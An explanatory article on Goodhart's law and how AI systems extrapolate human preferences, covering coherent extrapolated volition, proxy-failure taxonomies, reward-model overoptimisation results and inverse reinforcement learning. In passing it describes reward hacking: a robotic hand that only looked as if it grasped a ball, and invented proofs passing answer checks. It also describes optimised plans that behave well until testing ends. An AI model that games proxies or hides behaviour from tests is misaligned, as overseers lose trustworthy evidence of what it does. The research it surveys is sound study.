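# Goodhart's law and the extrapolation of human preferences for AI

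## What it means to extrapolate human preferences

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on human preferences has to extend them to cases people have not judged. Its designers can collect only a finite number of opinions about answers, actions and outcomes, so the system will eventually have to make a choice that nobody considered. It then relies on some rule for applying the old judgements to the new case. A rule can agree with people on every case they have judged and still go badly wrong on a new one. The risk grows when the system searches hard for whatever the rule scores highest, because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody selects for high scores. Economists and AI researchers call this tendency Goodhart's law.

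### Utility functions, proxies and optimisation pressure

Suppose a head teacher wants her pupils to understand their subjects and enjoy school. A utility function would give every possible school year a score, with higher scores for the years she prefers and larger gaps for stronger preferences. A year of good lessons and happy pupils might score 10, good lessons and miserable pupils 6, and chaos 0. Anyone who had the function could act for her without further instructions by picking the option with the highest score, or the highest average score where the outcome is uncertain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of the field's assumptions, cites a family of theorems showing that any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality can be represented this way. People often break these axioms, so a utility function can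 at best approximate their preferences.

The head teacher cannot write her function down, so she uses exam results as a proxy, meaning a measure, rule or learned function that stands in for what she wants. Across ordinary schools, good results and good understanding mostly go together, so she does little harm by using results to choose between two textbooks. Now suppose she rebuilds the whole timetable, hour by hour, and keeps only what raises results. She cuts music and sport, and pupils spend the spring practising old papers. She is now applying far more optimisation pressure, meaning that she selects much more strongly for a high score on the proxy, and results keep rising after pupils' understanding has stopped improving.

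Extrapolation in AI has the same parts but higher stakes. The target values are what the people concerned want, or would endorse on reflection. The familiar range is the set of cases that a system learned its proxy from, or that people have judged. People disagree about whether the target values are fully defined outside that range.

### Two senses of extrapolation

Extrapolating a preference can mean generalising it. Someone who condemns cruelty to dogs and pigs may never have thought about octopuses, and a system that serves her has to decide whether her objection covers them too. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, describe this skill as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general one.

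Extrapolating preferences can also mean predicting what a person would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade because she would ask for it if she could see the shelf. In this sense of extrapolation, the system may depart from what the person said, which a system that only generalises is not permitted to do.

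The best-known proposal of this predictive kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and guesses that it is in box A, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. It is easy to say that Fred "really" wants box B because learning where the diamond is would hardly change him.

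Harder questions require more extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's next example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what he would want an AI's code to look like. By the time Fred could answer, he would have had years of education and dropped many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present Fred and the Fred who could answer "distance". At short distance, a person would readily agree with the extrapolation once somebody explained it. At medium distance, he would first need long education and argument. At long distance, his present self could not understand it. Yudkowsky also defines "spread", which is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "muddle", which is how far it contradicts itself.

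Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The clause about the people we wished we were is the most important. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, though Fred firmly wants it today. This verdict is easy to accept, but it rests on the authority of a person who does not yet exist, which is the part of the proposal most open to objection.

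"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. In Arbital's illustration, the AI prevents people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone would still want that on reflection, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because no such agreement exists. Yudkowsky called the first extrapolation an initial dynamic, a starting procedure whose first job is to find out what procedure humanity would want instead. He wrote that he might scrap the whole scheme within a year. Arbital treats it as a target for builders who can already align an AI with very complicated goals, and advises against it for anyone's first attempt.

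Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, set out a detailed proposal in 2019 that starts from the preferences people have now. It builds on partial preferences, which are preferences between two situations that differ in one respect, with all else held fixed. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down a dark alley for fear of being mugged. Armstrong locates these preferences in people's mental models of the world, and he acknowledges that the facts don't require this definition. Since most people have few such thoughts at any given moment, the method also counts the answers they would give to short hypothetical questions, as long as the question doesn't push them into an unusual state of mind.

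In the synthesis, an algorithm first groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group to every possible situation, but only on that group's narrow subject. A fear of mugging, for example, might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. The algorithm then puts the results on a common scale, weights them by how strongly the person holds them, and adds them up. Contradictory preferences mostly lead to compromises. In Armstrong's example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

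The weights given to a person's preferences are adjusted by meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. For example, a man might give weight 5 to his own comfort and 4 to helping strangers, but wish he were more generous. The synthesis might change the weights to 4 and 6, which would lead him to choose a donation over a holiday. The result is a single utility function for one person at roughly one time.

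Most of the difficulty is in the generalising stage. Many people value happy conscious experience, but nobody can say whether an arbitrary physical system contains any. When readers raised this problem, Armstrong accepted that standard machine learning could not solve it, and he assigned it to an earlier stage that fixes what a person's concepts refer to.

Armstrong's method and Yudkowsky's overlap more than their starting points suggest. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy, Armstrong's synthesis keeps the wish for happiness and drops the wish to date that person, much as Yudkowsky's extrapolation gives Fred box B. And any useful prediction of what a wiser humanity would want has to generalise from what actual people have said and done. The methods differ in how far they let a person change before determining what he wants.

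### From monetary policy to AI

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1970s paper, describes what he calls Britain's troublesome experience with the new approach to monetary management it adopted in 1971. Many central banks were then starting to target the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had failed. Oil shocks and inflation explained part of this, but the relationships seemed to fail worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

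At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for control purposes. In his later account, *Goodhart's law*, republished in 2018, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He still offers two mechanisms. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it want to show that they succeeded. The law's popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

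Both of Goodhart's mechanisms need people who respond to the target, but the worry about AI is broader. Yudkowsky described it in 2004, without Goodhart's name, when he imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI finds a better way to score without anyone gaming a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made the connection to Goodhart's law explicit. It describes the failure as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes useless or harmful, and it distinguishes several ways this can happen.

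Goodhart himself later co-wrote *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper models a prediction formula that statisticians fit to honest data and then apply to people who can alter their recorded traits at a cost. The statisticians can calculate the direction of the formula's errors and, in some cases, correct for them in advance. That result depends on knowing what manipulation costs, and nobody has a comparable figure for an AI that searches for unforeseen ways to satisfy a proxy.

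### How present systems receive a proxy

Developers of current language models give them a proxy in two main ways. One is a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to predict how much people would like an answer. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train the reward model to give the chosen answer a higher numerical score, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

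To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two answers A and B, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))),

where U is the utility of an answer and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. At β = 1, an answer that is better by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by three points wins 95%. Training runs the formula backwards: if A wins 73% of comparisons, A must be worth about one point more. The formula treats every lapse as random noise. People also err in regular ways, swayed by how a question is framed or by a dread of losses, and a regular error looks to the reward model exactly like a preference.

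A reward model extrapolates human preferences as soon as it is used. It learns from raters' judgments of a sample of answers, but it scores any answer, including kinds that no rater saw.

The other way is to write principles down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe at length the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to Anthropic, the document plays a crucial role in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported the new text as a move away from a simple list of principles. Anthropic now aims for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", which leaves much of the extrapolation to the model. The word "wise" applies to every case, whereas a short rule covers only a few, but it is less clear than a rule because its meaning in a strange case depends on what the model learned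 in training. That learned understanding is the proxy that governs the model's behaviour, and it may not match the text.

### Why the familiar range runs out

A system with a narrow task, such as sorting post, will rarely meet a new moral question, and its owner can tell it to set aside any envelope it cannot read. Setting aside unfamiliar cases works less well as a system becomes more powerful, partly because its own actions change the world. An AI that runs laboratories or advises governments helps to create situations with no precedent, and declining to act in them also has consequences that nobody has judged. *Value generalisation theory of change*, a recent essay by Armstrong, lists some of the beings such a future might contain: imperfect copies of human minds running on computers, hive minds, and mixtures of humans and language models. The instruction "prevent human suffering" is clear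 enough today, but applying it to these beings requires deciding who counts as human and what counts as suffering. Armstrong doubts that anyone can write down a definition that holds across all possible futures.

Optimisation pressure also drives a system out of the familiar range, even when the world around it doesn't change. The system searches for the highest score on its proxy, and Armstrong expects many high scores to lie in unusual cases at the edges of a goal, where the score no longer matches the desired result. He has worked on designs that avoid the problem by doing less, such as an AI that only answers questions from inside a sealed system, or one that must keep its effects on the world small. He reports that these designs work to some extent, but have a very narrow range of safe uses. The argument therefore applies to systems that people want to use for open-ended work, not to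 narrow tools.

### Which extrapolations count as failures

Because extrapolation is unavoidable, we need to define when it has gone wrong. One natural way is to classify failures by how the extrapolation treats a value. A reversal ranks as good what the target values rank as bad, or vice versa. An amplification gives one value far more weight than people would accept. Indifference gives no weight to something people value. All three definitions depend on the target values, and people disagree about how to identify them.

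An AI could be guided by people's present opinions, but those opinions may be mistaken. Arbital asks what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Other writers doubt that preferences are the right standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold an AI to norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, which makes the choice of standard a matter of governance.

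Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to go far enough to discover which of our ordinary practices later generations will regard as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If an AI acted to close the schools, nearly everyone alive would judge that it had failed. Those same people might approve after long reflection, but their only evidence for that would be the AI's own claim.

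## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

An AI will work from a proxy for the target values whichever standard people choose for them, so one can study why proxies fail without settling on a standard. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which selecting for a measure (M) breaks its statistical link with the goal (G) it stands in for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could occur in a nursing home where an AI plans the residents' days.

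### Regressional failure

Suppose the AI ranks activities by residents' ratings. Each rating (M) reflects how good the activity was for the residents (G), plus noise from anything else that affected their answers that day, such as the weather or the lunch. In symbols, M = G + noise. An activity with a very high rating is probably good, but noise probably also raised its rating, so its true value tends to be lower than its rating.

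If G and the noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0, the expected shortfall is easy to calculate:

E[G given M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With both variances at 1, half the spread in the ratings comes from real differences between activities, so an activity rated 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the noise has variance 4, only a fifth of the spread is real, and the same rating of 4 implies an expected value of 0.8.

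The managers will be disappointed but not harmed. With the smaller noise, an activity rated 4 has less than one chance in 400 of being worse than average. With the larger noise, the chance is about 19%, which is still much better than picking at random. Selecting harder also continues to help. With the smaller noise, the top-rated of 1,000 activities has an expected true value of about 2.3, and the top-rated of a million about 3.4. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a slightly more general version of the formula and point out that if nothing else went wrong, the true value would always rise with the proxy.

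Statisticians call this disappointment the optimiser's curse, a name that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) credits to Smith and Winkler. Estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high on average for whichever option has the highest estimate. The standard correction is to shrink each estimate towards the typical value, as the formula does when it turns a 4 into a 2. Shrinking can also improve the choice when some ratings are noisier than others. An activity rated 3 with noise variance 1 has an expected value of 1.5, so it is a better choice than one rated 4 with noise variance 4, which has an expected value of 0.8.

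Demski and Garrabrant give a more striking case, in which the target has variance 1 and the error is always either +10 or −10. A score of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1, so the correction removes nearly all the noise. However, the correction needs an accurate description of how values and errors are distributed, and the calculation is often too large to do. An AI that extrapolates preferences to unfamiliar cases is especially unlikely to have that description.

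### Extremal failure

More optimisation makes things worse only if the relation between M and G is different at high scores than in the familiar range. Suppose the AI learns from short visits that residents like company. The true benefit of h hours of company a day is h − h²/16, but nobody has judged a visit longer than two hours. Within that range, the rule "one point per hour" overstates the benefit by at most a quarter of a point. The true benefit peaks at 4 points after eight hours and returns to zero at sixteen. If the resident is never left alone, the true benefit is −12 points, while the proxy score is 24.

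This example contains no noise. The AI fitted a straight line to a curve because the bend was too small to notice in the data, an error that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Beyond eight hours, the proxy and the goal move in opposite directions, which is how a reversal happens. A proxy can also fail at the extremes because it omits an attribute that people care about.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish model insufficiency from a change in regime. In a change in regime, the AI has learned the correct relation for the familiar range, but a different relation holds outside it. For example, a resident who says yes to an outing usually wants to go, but an AI that searches for the highest rate of agreement may discover that residents agree to anything when they are too drowsy to follow the question. More data from alert residents would not reveal the problem.

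Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it may not appear under weak optimisation. A careful probability estimate could in principle account for the danger, but they doubt that any estimate stays reliable for proposals that a system has optimised to score well on it. They add that human judgement would also be unreliable for proposals optimised to look good to people.

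### Causal and adversarial failure

In causal failure, somebody acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and the action breaks the measure's connection to the target. Happy residents smile more, so the AI might count smiles on camera. If it then has the staff coax people into smiling, the count rises but nobody is happier. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which fills the solar system with smiley faces, makes the same mistake on a larger scale. But the failure can occur at ordinary scores too, since a coaxed smile adds no happiness even on a day with few smiles.

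Causal failure can occur even when a planner starts with accurate knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who understands how wind speed varies across a region and builds windmills where it is highest. Enough windmills will slow the wind, making the planner's map of wind speeds inaccurate.

Adversarial failure involves someone else with different goals. If the managers renew the catering contract according to residents' ratings, the caterer can serve cake on survey days. Incentives can also create what they were meant to remove. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

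They also show that an adversary can exploit the regulator's selection. Suppose a menu's rating is its real benefit plus some irrelevant appeal, X, which averages zero. The caterer proposes menus for which its profit times X is high. Across all possible menus, that product has no correlation with profit. But the managers keep menus with high ratings, where X is mostly positive, and among those menus the product is positively correlated with profit, so the managers' choice serves the caterer too.

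Demski and Garrabrant argue that an AI can face adversaries even when it searches alone, because a large enough search space is bound to include plans or programs that themselves follow adversarial strategies. These may behave well until testing is over. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that the four failures tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They offer no measurements for this order, but their warning that fixing one failure leaves the others does not depend on it.

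The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed, and in the regressional case M and G remain as closely related as before.

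### Light and heavy tails

The nursing home calculation assumed normally distributed noise, in which enormous errors practically never happen. The result changes when such errors are merely uncommon. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. If P(X > x) is e^(−x), the tail is light, and the chance of exceeding 10 is about 1 in 22,000, while exceeding 100 is practically impossible. If P(X > x) is 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and the chances of exceeding 10 and 100 are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

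The proxy can again be written as M = G + X, where X is the error. When G and X are both normally distributed, a very high M usually comes from a high G and a high X together. When X is heavy-tailed and G is not, a very high M almost always comes from a very large error, whatever the value of G. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the required score rises without limit, the expected G of the options that reach it returns to the average of all options, so in the limit selecting on M brings no expected gain in G. The proof assumes that G and X are independent, that G has a finite average and a tail sufficiently lighter than that of X, and that X meets a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. If X instead has a tail lighter than every exponential, and G has no upper limit, the expected G grows without limit.

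El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and finds that the outcome then depends on more than the tails. In one of its cases, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal towards zero, and faster when the error has the lighter tail.

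### Penalties for straying from the original model

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give it than the original was, then average over the new model's answers. If the new model always gives one answer that the original gave one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats. Training then maximises

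average proxy score − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the model near the familiar range, where the reward model's errors are small.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed. For any average score and any divergence above zero, some model achieves that score within that divergence. The construction moves a small share of probability to answers with extreme scores. Suppose the original model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³. A new model that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average score by about 15 points with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. A model that exceeds a million in one answer out of 100,000 gains the same 15 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t is instead e^(−t),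 which is a light tail, a 10-point gain of this kind requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however rare the extreme answers are.

If the true value of answers is light-tailed, a tiny divergence from the original model cannot raise the average true value by much. The new model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while its users are no better off than with the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but they prove only that the benefit of training is lost, and some further cause would be needed to leave users worse off than before training.

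The theorem assumes that scores have a finite average and depend only on the finished text, and that the model writes by adding each word to what came before. Language models trained on ratings of whole answers fit this description. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true value, but it shows only that such models exist, and training might not find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, which might leave room for real improvement. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. Within that limit, a model can raise its score by giving better answers or by giving rare answers with huge errors, and once scores are high, making the errors more extreme raises the score more than improving quality does.

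They also show that with light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. This requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and they show how easily the conclusion fails otherwise. Suppose the true value has a standard normal distribution. Ordinary answers, whose value lies between −1 and 1, have errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers have no error. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, and every tail is light. An answer without error scores at least 10 only if its true value is at least 10, which has a probability below 1 in 10²². An ordinary answer needs an error of about 9 or more, which has a probability of a few in a million. Nearly every answer that scores at least 10 is therefore ordinary. However high the required score, the average true value of the answers that reach it never rises above 1, the upper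 limit for ordinary answers.

To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, while the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added over 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed errors don't seem to have been a problem for these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future rewards may come from areas such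 as finance, where heavy tails are common. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured true reward falling under optimisation, in what became the standard experiment. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its scores the "gold" reward and treated them as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

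They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself towards answers with high proxy scores. In both cases, gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold reward followed these curves:

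best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Because the form also predicted results outside the range used to choose it, it is less likely that it just happened to fit the original data.

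Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so gold reward took longer to decline. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which gold reward peaked. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, although the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

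Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Regressional failure could explain why gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it declines. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. They observed light tails in the open reward models they tested. If the errors had also been independent of true value, gold reward would not have declined, so they suspect that errors and true value depend on each other. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

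Later training methods have not removed the problem. Some developers now train language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true reward. Other developers replace human raters with AI judges or automatic checks such as software tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these signals are still proxies. For example, a check of only the final answer gives the same mark to a valid proof and an invented one that reaches the right answer.

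Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold reward attainable with each proxy rose roughly in line with √(ln C), where C is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln C) only from about 2.5 to 3.6, and another increase of the same size would take more than a billion comparisons.

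The rule comes from a simple model in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed value. With C comparisons, raters see at most 2C answers, and a system can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows no faster than √(2 ln n), so the possible gain is limited in the same way. A similar argument limits the gain to a multiple of √K, where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. K should therefore grow in step with ln C. A smaller K wastes information from the comparisons, and a larger K risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

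This model leaves out extrapolation, because in it a judgement about one answer gives no information about answers that nobody has judged. The experiment did require extrapolation, since the test prompts were new, and the same rule still fitted well. With the smallest proxy and error-free comparisons, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while growth in proportion to C explained 57%. Growth in line with ln C explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

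The safe distance from the original model depends on how many judgements support the proxy, so developers can no longer treat it as a fixed number to find by trial. Collecting ten times as many judgements extends it only slightly. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written, rather than training a language model against their proxies.

Their true reward was also another model's score, as it was for Gao and colleagues, who warned that this setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what those people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human raters approved of what they saw, so a proxy that predicted their labels perfectly would have scored the behaviour highly too.

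## Why familiar cases leave unfamiliar ones undecided

Even if people's judgements contained no mistakes, an AI would still have to guess what they want in new cases. Suppose a woman tells a gardening AI how much she would value one, two or three trees in her small garden. She scores them at 5, 8 and 9 points, and each score is exactly right. The AI needs a rule for any number of trees, x, and all four of these rules fit her answers:

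| Rule | 1 tree | 2 trees | 3 trees | 7 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6x − x² | 5 | 8 | 9 | −7 |
| B: 6x − x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 5 | 8 | 9 | 113 |
| C: 6x − x² up to x = 6, and 0 beyond | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| D: 9.5 − 4.5 × (1/3)^(x − 1) | 5 | 8 | 9 | about 9.5 |

Suppose rule D describes what she wants. Each extra tree pleases her less than the one before, but she never minds having another. Rule A is then a reversal, because it makes seven trees bad when she would be glad of them, and an AI that followed it would pay someone to fell them. Rule B is an amplification. Under rule B, seven trees are worth more than twelve times as much as three, so the AI would sacrifice far too much of the other things she cares about to get them. Rule C is a case of indifference. It gives seven trees no weight, so the AI would let a builder clear them all to save her a few pounds.

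Rule D could itself be wrong. Seven trees might leave her garden dark and her drains full of roots, in which case A is right and D commits the reversal. Her answers fit both rules equally well. They don't even narrow the range of possible scores for seven trees, since the rule

6x − x² + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits them for every value of k, and a suitable k gives seven trees any score at all. With k = 0.1, for example, the score is 5.

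The AI could ask her about four trees. Rules A and C give 8, B gives 14 and D gives about 9.3, so her answer would eliminate at least two of the four rules. But A and C agree up to six trees, and whatever she answered, countless other rules would still fit.

The harm from a wrong rule depends partly on who chooses the number of trees. Under A and C, the score is highest at three trees, so an AI that chooses the number stays within the familiar range and she loses at most half a point. Under B, the score keeps rising, past 900,000 at a hundred trees, so the AI would plant until the garden was full. A and C do their harm when the number is unfamiliar and the AI didn't choose it, for instance when she inherits a house that already has seven trees.

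One could tell the AI to prefer the simplest rule that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. The simplest of the four is probably A, which is the reversal if D describes her wishes. Nothing about her or her garden guarantees that the simplest rule is the right one.

### What behaviour leaves open

The garden example assumed that the woman's scores were correct. Real people forget and misjudge things, so an AI that learns by watching them has to work out both what they want and what mistakes they make. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the task has no unique answer, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't provide one.

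Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. A planner, p, turns R into behavior and contains all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. Her policy, π, lists what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. To give the AI the best possible chance, they assume that it already knows π perfectly and could learn nothing more by watching her, but it still has to split π into p and R.

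Suppose a woman waters her roses every evening except Friday, when she forgets. The sensible account is that she wants healthy roses and has an imperfect memory, but other accounts predict exactly the same behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this routine whatever her reward function is.
- She plans perfectly and wants precisely what she does, dry Fridays included.
- She wants the roses dead, and plans so perversely that she behaves just like a forgetful rose lover.

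An AI that only imitated her would not need to know what she wants. The question matters once the AI controls a sprinkler system, which can do things she never did. On the sensible account, the AI should water the roses on Fridays too. If she wants nothing, any action is acceptable. If she wants exactly what she does, the AI should leave the roses dry on Fridays, and if she wants them dead, it should cut off the water.

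The trick works for any person and any reward function, because we can always suppose a planner that ignores R and produces π. The AI also cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and others about regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The AI cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the woman's behaviour.

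Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once a learner favours simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. A program can reproduce the woman's whole policy from any account that fits her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such account can be much simpler than the policy. "She wants nothing and follows π" and "she wants exactly what π does" both come very close to that limit, because each needs only π and a few extra instructions.

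Simplicity also fails to exclude the account on which she wants the roses dead. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so the account in which she hates roses is about as simple as the one in which she loves them.

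Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the simplest ones. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The case against relying on simplicity holds even if the conjecture is false, because a very short sensible account would still have a reversed version of about the same length.

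A more serious weakness is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions and argue that designers have to build some into an AI. One is the assumption of random error in the formula for reward models, which they think is too strong. Armstrong's later synthesis of partial preferences assumes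 instead that certain thoughts count as preferences, so it uses evidence from inside the head. An AI that asks the woman what she wants still needs such assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the AI has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. For example, if people get what they want more often than they would by chance, the woman doesn't want her roses dead. It is harder to say whether not watering them on Fridays is a lapse or a preference, and most real disputes about what somebody wants are more like this second question.

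### When a concept splinters

An AI can also know exactly what people want today and still misjudge what they want once their concepts stop fitting the world. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death, which people before the twentieth century defined as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and have her walking the next day, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People now generally use brain death instead, and would need another definition if doctors learned to reconstruct brains.

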